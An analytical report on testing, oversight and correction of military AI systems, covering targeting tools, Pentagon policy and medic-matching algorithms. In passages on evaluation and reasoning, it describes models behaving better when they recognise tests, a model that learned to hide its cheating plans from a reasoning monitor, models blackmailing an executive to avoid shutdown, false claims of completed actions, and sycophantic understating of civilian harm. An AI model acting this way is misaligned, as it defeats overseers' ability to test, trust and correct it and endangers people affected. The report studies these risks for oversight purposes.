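A language model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In some of Anthropic's 2025 misalignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Mentioning a test doesn't prove that a model acts differently because of it, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this recognition. The same doubt applies to AISI's September 2026 results on GPT-6 Astra.

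A model's ability to recognise tests can badly distort its score. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10 per cent of real tasks but in only 1 per cent of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises one test in ten, testers will measure a failure rate of 9.1 per cent, close to the real rate. If a later version recognises eight in ten, they will measure 2.8 per cent. The developer could then report that misbehaviour had fallen by more than two-thirds, although the rate in real tasks was still 10 per cent.

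Military tests may be especially easy for language models to recognise, since exercises tend to use invented countries, tidy databases and enemies that appear at planned times. This problem is limited to language models and systems built on them, because a program that only classifies vehicles cannot recognise that it is being tested.

### Reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers can compare this reasoning with the answer. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use and found cases where the reasoning contradicted the answer. In some, the model had invented facts or citations, or claimed to have done things it had not. A tester who saw only the answers might have attributed these to ignorance.

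In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), one of the studies CNAS relies on, OpenAI researchers trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever its reasoning contained a plan to cheat. With strong enough penalties, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to do so. It still earned points for cheating and lost them only for writing down the plan, so the training favoured cheating without a written plan.

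CNAS argues that if the Pentagon rejects every model whose reasoning looks bad, developers have an incentive to make the reasoning look better without fixing the behaviour, which would leave the Pentagon with models that are harder to check. The Pentagon would do better to judge models by their actions, use the reasoning to find out why they acted, and ask developers whether they have trained on the reasoning itself. Even reasoning that developers haven't trained on is incomplete evidence, because a model can write a plausible account that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

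### Test ranges and outside testers

In June 2025 Anthropic gave leading models access to the email of a fictional company, where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and they regularly did. Critics called the scenario unrealistic, and the researchers agreed that a real deployment was unlikely to present so many cues at once. CNAS replies that a failure in a contrived setting still limits how much assurance a developer can offer. That is fair, but an army can learn little from the test about how often a model would fail when working with an ordinary planning staff.

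CNAS therefore wants test environments that copy real national-security systems, much as cyber ranges copy real networks. A good one would need the flaws found in real working data, such as duplicate records, half-finished messages and target files with old photographs. It would also need reliable isolation, which the tests behind the Claude break-ins lacked.

Testers can avoid part of the recognition problem with what CNAS calls control evaluations. People play the role of a misaligned model, with the access it would have, perhaps to email and code, and look for ways to do harm without triggering the safeguards. If they succeed, the safeguards are too weak, whatever the model's real goals. However, the team may miss methods that a very capable model would find.

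Independent evaluators matter because developers have an interest in good results and because different testers find different faults, as OpenAI and AISI did with Astra. CNAS also recommends that agencies buy from at least two developers, so that they can use one company's model to check another's. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic makes this harder by removing one of the few possible suppliers.

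Since tests can miss a planted or accidental fault, a buyer may also want to know how the developer trained the model. CNAS says cryptographic techniques can make training records verifiable. In a simple version, the developer computes a short fingerprint of each training file and deposits the fingerprints with a third party before training starts. Changing even one word of a file would change its fingerprint. An inspector could later ask for a sample of files and confirm that they match, without the developer publishing the whole collection. But a match shows only that a file hasn't changed since the deposit, not that it is harmless or that the developer used no others. Proving those things while protecting trade secrets is still a research problem.

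MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. These records would help trace faults in AI-written programs. The instruction doesn't appear to require a record of how developers trained the models.

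### The commander's screen

Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a decision-support system that gives analysts a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An officer with a few minutes can read the list but would struggle to repeat the analysis behind it.

A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that the system correctly identifies about 90 of every 100 targets it marks "90 per cent". Calibration and accuracy can both fail when conditions change. Defense One reported that the Air Force system that was right 25 per cent of the time in 2021 had shown about 90 per cent confidence. An officer who believed the score would have expected about ten errors in every 100 detections, but the system made about 75.

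What the score refers to also matters. A strike might depend on three judgements: that the vehicle is a launcher, that it belongs to the enemy, and that no civilians are nearby. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 73 per cent. An operator who sees 90 per cent on the screen for the first judgement can easily mistake it for the chance that all three are right.

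The date of a source is easier to understand than a probability. The building in Minab was on the target list because of an old record, and reviewers had relied on seven-year-old imagery. If 2 per cent of listed military sites changed use each year, about 13 per cent of entries would be wrong after seven years, even if all had been correct at the start. Showing the date of the newest image beside each target would have given reviewers a reason to ask for a newer one.

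Another risk, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways call sycophancy, is that a language model drafting the estimate of civilian harm may understate the expected deaths when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. An officer can't detect this from the estimate alone and would need to see the inputs, such as the number of people in the building and the size of the bomb.

### Explanations and trust

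DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, on the theory that soldiers would use a system better if it explained its output. The programme managers' retrospective (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reported that people preferred systems that explained their output, and that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. But the explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse.

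Other experiments have been less favourable to explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were, on tasks that included law-school admission questions. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, an effect that would make them worse than no explanation for a targeting officer.

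*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) helps reconcile the two findings. Its 731 participants had to find the exit from a maze after an AI system suggested an answer. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer quick to check, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. On easy mazes the explanation made little difference, because people could check the answer without it.

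Delaying the AI's advice can also help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people followed wrong advice less often when they had to commit to their own answer first or wait before seeing the AI's. They also liked those designs least, so officers may avoid such a system if its use is optional.

All these participants were civilians doing low-stakes tasks, so the effects may differ in size in a targeting cell. The pattern is still plausible enough to guide design. An officer can check a dated image with the suspected launcher circled, while a fluent paragraph about why the vehicle is probably a launcher mostly encourages the officer to agree.

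### Records for investigators

After a bad strike, an investigator has to reconstruct what was on the screen. A useful decision log would record the version of the model, the data it used, its output and confidence, who saw the output and for how long, what they changed, and who approved the attack. Such a log could settle several disputes over Gaza and Minab, including whether officers really spent 20 seconds on each name that Lavender produced and whether anyone at Centcom opened the school's file in Maven.

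Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve logs and readable reasoning for decision-support systems, and to name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that uses them. Logs would also help distinguish bad data from misalignment. A correct calculation from an old record would point to bad data, while a strange ranking despite fresh evidence would be a reason to look for misalignment.

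Secrecy limits who can use such records. The Pentagon's inventories of AI systems are secret, according to Toh and Ayoub, although unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, though the document is unclassified. The only public version dates from 2018. The new one envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that AI-enhanced decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

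Vendors can keep information even from the Pentagon. In guidelines issued in 2021, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from technology companies, asked suppliers to fill in worksheets on how they tested their systems and prevented tampering. The unit's review a year later found that suppliers tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit took the guidelines off its website in 2025.

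Contracts can solve some of this if the buyer insists on the right terms early enough. The September instruction on software, for instance, requires approved AI services to let designated officials audit and monitor their use. A similar clause for targeting systems could give the government ownership of the logs, in a format it can read without the vendor's help.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive allows such weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding to check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

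It is hard to tell how much this restrains anyone. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever needed the senior review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that had changed. Officials can waive the review for "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Since 2025 they have had to tell the congressional defence committees about waivers.

The wording on tests has also changed. In 2012, testing had to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimise failures such as unintended attacks on civilians. Under the 2023 text, it has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they are. The newer phrase more accurately reflects what testing a learned system can show, but the text gives no number or method, so each reviewer has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

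The directive doesn't cover decision-support systems, which is its largest gap. Software that recommends 1,000 targets to busy officers needs no senior review under this rule, though a drone that picks its own target may need two. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to such software and require legal reviews of it as a "means or method of warfare". The directive also excludes cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), so it would not apply to a military agent that attacked networks.

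The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive. He gave it 90 days, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new text, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than starting again.

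### Congress and the testing office

Congress sets further rules in the National Defense Authorization Act, its yearly defence policy law. LawAI, a legal research institute, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act, many of them intended to speed up adoption. The table lists the three most relevant to testing, along with the main proposals for 2027.

| Provision | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
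| 2026 act, section 1533 | A standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models | Law |
| 2026 act, section 1535 | A committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI | Law |
| 2026 act, section 6603 | Testing standards for intelligence agencies before they buy AI, including commercial models for classified use | Law |
| 2027 Senate draft | Human supervision and shut-off, records of target-selection data and logic, a repository of incidents | Proposal |
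| 2027 House draft | AI incident reporting, a framework for rapid deployment, an update of autonomy policy | Proposal |

The three sections of the 2026 act require officials to write a standard that models must meet, but do not set one. Their effect depends on whether the resulting framework treats alignment separately from accuracy, as CNAS recommends.

The Senate committee's draft for 2027 is more specific. It would put the directive's review process into law and require that operators be able to monitor a system, intervene and take manual control. The repository would cover near misses and unintended behaviour as well as failures. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House Armed Services Committee's draft also has a section on AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Negotiators were still working on the final act in November, according to Defense Daily's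 *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, so any of these provisions could still be removed.

The Senate draft would also give new work to a shrinking office. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of 268 weapons systems and checks that the services and their vendors test them properly. Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth halved its staff and ended its contractor support. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The draft would have this office ensure that autonomous systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", which is about the most expensive kind of testing.

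Another section of the Senate draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside such a command would know the equipment well, but they would work for the people responsible for fielding it.

### International commitments

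No treaty deals specifically with military AI. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law, but it doesn't oblige them to publish the result, and the United States is not a party.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, contains the most relevant promise on transparency. It says that a state's own defence personnel should be able to see and audit a system's methods, data sources and documentation. It also calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. The declaration is not legally binding, and no inspectors check compliance.

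Support for such statements seems to be weakening. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a blueprint at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, Reuters reported, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

### Delay and openness

People who want less testing can point to soldiers who die while a useful system waits for approval. A base without drone defences, for example, is exposed every night. A Pentagon memo, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, tells officials who approve such defences to treat delay as an operational risk. It also tells them to reuse earlier test data and to grant interim approvals where tests show that the risk is low or manageable.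 Anyone who refuses a request must document the reasons, but the memo's published summary mentions no such requirement for approvals.

Much of this is sensible. Repeating a safety review of the same jammer in the same configuration wastes time that soldiers may not have. But it is harder to tell whether a learned system is still the same. The Air Force's recognition software failed when only the camera angle changed, and a commercial language model may change every few weeks.

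Khlaaf and Myers West reply to the broader argument about an arms race in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They point out that American engineers worked out how to set limits on nuclear risk during the Cold War arms race. One of them, Chauncey Starr, proposed that nuclear power should never expose people to a yearly risk of death above about 100 in a million. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet established safety-engineering thresholds like this one, and they argue that unreliable systems would weaken the United States against China. Their comparison is strongest for equipment that will be in service for decades, and less persuasive for an imperfect jammer that soldiers need this month, because they may have no other defence.

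Skipping tests doesn't always save time. The Army had a contract worth up to $22 billion for an augmented-reality headset. The headset had already cost about $1.5 billion when a congressman revealed that most soldiers who tried it had reported at least one physical impairment. A 2022 audit had found that officials never defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept it.

The Pentagon now plans to use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which autonomous systems to buy in quantity, two officials wrote in an October 2026 letter about Project Agincourt, its new programme for such systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test available, but it is much more likely to show the Pentagon that a drone missed a tank than that it hit the wrong house, because the people who know about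 the house are usually on the other side of the front.

Disclosing how a military AI system works can help an enemy evade it. If militants knew that a system gave weight to frequent changes of phone, they could keep the same phone, and an enemy who knew which camera angle defeats a classifier would use it. That is a good reason to keep features, thresholds and known weaknesses secret from the public, but not from testers and investigators with security clearances or from the congressional committees that already receive notices of waivers. The public could still learn how many systems had passed a review, how many had received waivers and how often strikes hit the wrong target, because none of these figures would help an enemy hide its weapons.

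## Feedback and correction

Tests and logs can expose a fault, but the fault remains until someone corrects it and the correction reaches the people who use the system. War can interrupt this process at any step. If a program that searches drone video marks a bus garage as a launcher site, an analyst has to notice the mistake and record it, and someone has to find out what the building really is. Engineers then have to correct the database entry or retrain the model, testers have to check the new version, and every unit that uses the program has to hear about the change.

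| Step | How it can fail in war |
|---|---|
| Notice the error | The analyst has 20 seconds for each target |
| Record it | The note goes into a tool with no link to the target database, as with the Minab school |
| Establish the truth | The building is behind enemy lines, or a strike has destroyed the evidence |
| Change the model or data | Only the vendor can retrain the model, and the images are too secret to share |
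| Test the change | Commanders want the new version before the next operation |
| Tell the users | Jamming cuts off forward units, which keep using the old version |

If each step works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole process works only 26 per cent of the time. Making any single step perfect raises that to 33 per cent. Decision logs help with recording, and Palantir's later checks in Maven may help people notice old intelligence, but neither can get a correction to a unit that has no radio link. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor or no connectivity.

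Some errors require changes to training, to a system's design or to the rules on its use. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, describe four connected feedback loops, for operation, development, design and governance. Their example is a set of remotely activated guns that protect a base from car bombs. If a guard misidentifies a car, better training might be enough. If bystanders keep entering the area that the guns cover, the designers may have to change the system, and if no design keeps bystanders safe, officials may have to change the rules on using it. The slower loops often fail because committees settle the rules once and don't return to them. Heijnen and colleagues also say that good methods are lacking for a neglected stage between development and use, when someone has to adapt the system to a particular mission.

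### Training on human judgements

Developers can correct a language model without writing down exactly what it did wrong, by collecting people's choices between pairs of its answers to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

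If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1.1 raises that chance to 75 per cent. The developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit thousands of real comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce answers that score highly. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for answers unlike those that people compared.

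The comparisons record people's choices, which may be wrong. Suppose officers compare two intelligence summaries, an accurate one that admits doubt and a confident one that is wrong. Officers who check the sources always choose the accurate summary, but those who don't check prefer the confident one three times in four. If they check one pair in five, the accurate summary wins only 40 per cent of the comparisons. The reward model will score the confident summary higher, and training will produce more like it. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would only make the wrong ranking more certain. The officers would have to check more than a third of the pairs for the accurate summary to win a majority. The robot arm that only appeared to grasp an object was rewarded because its judges had the same weakness.

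### Matching a medic's decisions

Training on human judgements usually produces one model for everybody. DARPA's In the Moment programme tried instead to match an algorithm to the decisions of a particular trusted expert. It began with battlefield triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first, because experienced medics disagree about hard cases. DARPA's 2022 plan also called for a numerical alignment score to predict whether people would trust the algorithm. DARPA's *In the Moment* now calls the technology "super intelligence", although the published experiments used ordinary language models and a program that looks up similar past cases.

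*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes how people decide using 62 written scenarios and six attributes, such as fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (favouring patients who seem morally more deserving). Each answer was labelled as showing a high or low level of an attribute. To align a model, the researchers described the wanted attribute in its instructions and sampled five answers, then sampled five more using the opposite description. An answer gained votes when the model chose it under the wanted description and lost votes when the model chose it under the opposite one.

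With this method, the best model, Llama 2 13B, chose the intended answer 83 per cent of the time for high levels and 86 per cent for low ones, up from about half. Falcon 7B's score for high levels fell from 61 to 47 per cent. The scenario writers had made the labels obvious to human readers, so a good score shows that a model can follow a stated priority, not that it can triage well.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, measured the attributes in people. A medic read about two casualties and chose among several courses of action. One set of questions measured how strongly the medic favoured saving the most lives, and another how much weight the medic gave to patients' likely quality of life. An accurate profile needed 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but the team asked far fewer and estimated the rest of the profile statistically.

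One way to score the match is to subtract the gap between an algorithm's average attribute value and the target value from 1. Using this score, Kitware (2025), a software company in the programme, reported a 31 per cent average improvement over an unaligned baseline. But an average can hide differences between individual choices. If a medic always chooses an option worth 0.5, and an algorithm alternates between options worth 0 and 1, the algorithm gets a perfect score without ever making the medic's choice.

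Cohn and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of choices using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which usually runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a medic favours the more survivable patient in 80 per cent of cases and an algorithm does so in 60 per cent, the divergence is about 0.03. If the algorithm does so in only 20 per cent, it is about 0.28. This is a better measure, but it still doesn't show which patients the choices concern. A medic and an algorithm that both favour the more survivable patient 80 per cent of the time could disagree about as many as 40 in 100 patients.

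### Willingness to delegate

Cohn and colleagues tested whether people would hand decisions to an algorithm that decided as they did. In the first full trial, 32 medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics rated several anonymous decision-makers, and alignment did not significantly predict their trust. The team then shortened the scenarios and added injury-severity scores to make the trade-offs clearer. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for the attribute about saving the most lives, but not reliably for quality of life. When the team rescored that study with a new method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but researchers who choose a scoring method after seeing the results are more likely to find an effect by chance.

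A later experiment gives stronger support. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff on four attributes, including whether they favoured members of their own unit. The correlation between alignment and trust was significant but weak, at about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between an aligned algorithm and an unaligned baseline, 85 per cent of their choices were for the aligned one. These results are compatible, since someone might trust two algorithms almost equally and still consistently prefer one. The 85 per cent figure matches the programme's target for its second phase, which was to raise this preference from 60 to 85 per cent, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

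Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether the decision-makers were people or machines. British researchers used a similar design in October 2025, when medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton learned only afterwards that the "medic" they had assessed was AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence science laboratory, Dstl, gives no results from the trial. Hiding that a decision-maker is a machine isolates the effect of alignment, but it probably overstates how readily a medic would delegate to a known AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research suggesting that people are especially reluctant to delegate decisions with moral consequences.

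Willingness to delegate is also only a proxy for good care. None of these trust results shows that more patients would survive.

### When experts disagree

The best argument for matching one expert is predictability. If several choices are medically reasonable, a medic who hands some casualties over to the algorithm may have good reason to want it to choose as the medic would, because the medic can then predict its decisions and take responsibility for them.

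But an algorithm that copies an expert also copies preferences that should not affect treatment. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a case with two patients, a thief and a less seriously injured person who had tried to stop the theft. The unaligned model treated the thief first because the thief's injuries were more severe. A model set to give moral desert high weight treated the other patient first, and its explanation referred to that person's "moral merit". Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. A medic who treats a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded prisoner breaks this rule, and an algorithm matched to that medic would break it too. Dstl's question about favouring one's own side was harder because the casualties had comparable injuries.

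Averaging the experts' judgments would not settle their disagreements. If half would treat one severely wounded patient first and half would treat two moderately wounded ones, an algorithm that matched the average would in effect choose at random. It would be better for medical authorities to decide which priorities are acceptable, publish them, and let individual medics adjust the algorithm only within those limits. Casualties' chances would then depend less on whose preferences the local algorithm was set to follow.

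Matching human decisions is an even weaker aim for an adviser meant to catch mistakes. If a medic makes a clear error in 10 of 100 cases, an adviser that copies the medic perfectly catches none of them. An independent adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time would dispute eight of the 10 errors, but also 18 of the 90 correct decisions. Whether eight catches are worth 18 false alarms depends on how long the disputes take to check.

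*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a person willing to delegate every decision to a system must trust its beliefs completely, even if it shares that person's values. An algorithm with exactly the same priorities as a medic would still choose badly if it overestimated a patient's chance of survival.

### Why feedback is scarce

After a strike, the attacking force may never learn who was in the building, whereas doctors can find out later whether a patient lived. The force may not investigate, and the people it killed can't explain that the phone used to identify them belonged to a cousin. Survivors usually don't know that software labeled them, so they can't ask anyone to correct the label. If Airwars' lower estimate for Somalia is right, engineers who relied only on the civilian deaths that US forces have confirmed there would learn from about one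 in 18 of the civilian deaths.

Secrecy also weakens outside pressure to correct errors. Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point writing in a personal capacity, makes this argument in the Lawfare article *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor view AI as a "normal" technology, which institutions will adopt gradually because of cost, caution and regulation, but they make an exception for military AI. Sullivan explains why. In civilian use, a judge notices when a chatbot invents legal citations, and applicants can sue when hiring software discriminates. In military cases, classification hides the evidence, the state secrets privilege can keep it out of court, and judges tend to defer to the government.

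Market pressure is also weak, because civilians harmed by a bad targeting system are not customers who can stop buying it. Sullivan adds that the Pentagon signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which protects it from the failure of any one company. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) had made the related argument that commercial AI depends on favourable institutions that may not exist in war.

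Sullivan's argument is persuasive for targeting, though some outside pressure remains. Journalists and UN investigators revealed much of what is known about the Minab strike. But such inquiries are slow and tend to follow the worst cases. Engineers may never hear about less dramatic errors, and people inside the system have reasons to overlook them. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification and found that confirmation bias (the tendency to see what one expects) was a recurring problem.

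### Data that confirms itself

A system that directs searches to places where it has already found something can make a chance result look like a pattern. Suppose an army uses ten drones to look for hidden weapons stores in two districts that have the same number of them. In the first week it sends five drones to each district, and by luck they find six stores in the north and four in the south. From then on, a program sends eight drones to whichever district has more recorded finds and two to the other. Each drone finds an average of one store a week in either district.

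After ten more weeks, the record shows 86 finds in the north and 24 in the south. The north now looks more than three times as dangerous as the south, although nothing about it is different. Retraining the program on these totals would make the error worse. A simple correction is to compare finds per drone, which are about the same in both districts. The army could also send a few drones to places chosen at random, though it would miss some immediate finds.

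Directing searches can still be useful. *Generative AI for Social Impact* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that planning software for park rangers led to a five-fold increase in the detection of illegal snares. But this increase doesn't show what the rangers would have found in the areas they skipped.

Strike records are harder to correct. If an army makes 1,000 strikes on suspected militants and 100 of them kill the wrong person, but investigators discover only ten of these errors, the records will show an error rate of 1 per cent instead of 10. A model retrained on these records would treat the other 90 victims as examples of militants and give higher scores to people like them. This danger is hypothetical, but could arise wherever a force assumes that a strike was correct unless someone proves otherwise. Independent analysts could reduce it by examining random samples of people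 the system flagged and people it did not.

Supply clerks usually learn of mistakes much sooner than targeting officers do. A mechanic who opens an empty bin knows at once that a part is missing, and planners can compare a forecast with later orders. Cohn and colleagues say that clear measures and feedback make recommendations in logistics easier to check. However, surplus parts attract less attention than missing ones, and some shortages appear only in wartime.

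### Corrections to planning tools

Users often know about a change before it appears in any data. ARMOR, which Los Angeles airport began using in 2007, shows how hard it can be to act on that knowledge. The program used game theory to produce random security schedules that an attacker could not easily predict. Kong and colleagues, whose group developed it, say that the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals adopted the approach and that it saved more than $100 million.

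In an invented example, one patrol guards two terminals and stops any attack at the terminal where it is present. A successful attack does 3 units of harm at terminal A and 1 at terminal B. The best schedule puts the patrol at A 75 per cent of the time, which limits an attacker to an expected 0.75 units of harm at either terminal. If a visiting delegation raises the possible harm at B to 3, the old schedule lets an attacker expect 2.25 units there, because the program calculated it correctly from an objective that is now out of date. An even split would reduce this to 1.5.

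ARMOR's users often had to change its priorities, for instance to move staff for events like the Olympics. Kong and colleagues say that entering the new priorities was cumbersome and error-prone and often required sustained manual work. They propose that a language model translate a user's request into a rule or a new objective. A conventional planning program then works out schedules, and the language model runs simulations and revises its translation if the results don't meet the request. Finally, the user chooses among a few candidate plans.

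That last step matters because ordinary requests are ambiguous. In one of their examples, a user asks for 20 per cent more air marshals on the London route. If 20 of 200 marshals fly that route, the request could mean 24 marshals, or it could mean raising the route's share from 10 to 30 per cent, which would take 60. Showing both plans would reveal the difference, as long as the user also sees which routes would lose marshals. An army would also need to limit who could make such changes, since a hurried officer might remove a restriction that protects a hospital.

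Other planning tools learn from users' reactions. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025) describes Bayesian optimisation, in which a system tries a setting, receives feedback and uses it to choose the next one. The method often assumes that small changes in a plan have small effects, which can be badly wrong in war. If an enemy missile has a range of 40 kilometres, good feedback on routes that pass 60 and 50 kilometres away is a poor guide to one that passes at 39.

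### Fast updates and retesting

Daniels wants faster feedback between companies and the service members who use their products, along with tests of the AI in battlefield conditions that its training did not cover. Four technology companies supported his report for the Atlantic Council, which says donors had no control over its conclusions. Such feedback can come quickly in Ukraine, where the Test in Ukraine programme gives foreign manufacturers performance data from combat. The head of Brave1, the agency behind the programme, says manufacturers needn't wait months for testing permits. Sullivan objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer when a product fails.

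How much retesting an update needs depends on what has changed. Correcting a building's record requires a second person to check the evidence, but not a new trial of the whole system. Changing a planning rule requires rerunning old missions to see which plans differ. Retraining a model needs the most testing because it can alter the model's behaviour in cases unrelated to the correction. Testing all three equally would either delay simple corrections or leave retrained models undertested.

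An update can raise a model's total score and still be unsafe, because it can introduce new errors. If a model identifies 95 of 100 vehicles correctly, and an update corrects three of its five errors but introduces two new ones, the score rises to 96. Testers who compare only the totals will miss the new errors, and an officer who has learned where the old version fails will be unprepared for them. Testers should therefore compare the versions case by case and tell users about the two new errors and the three corrections.
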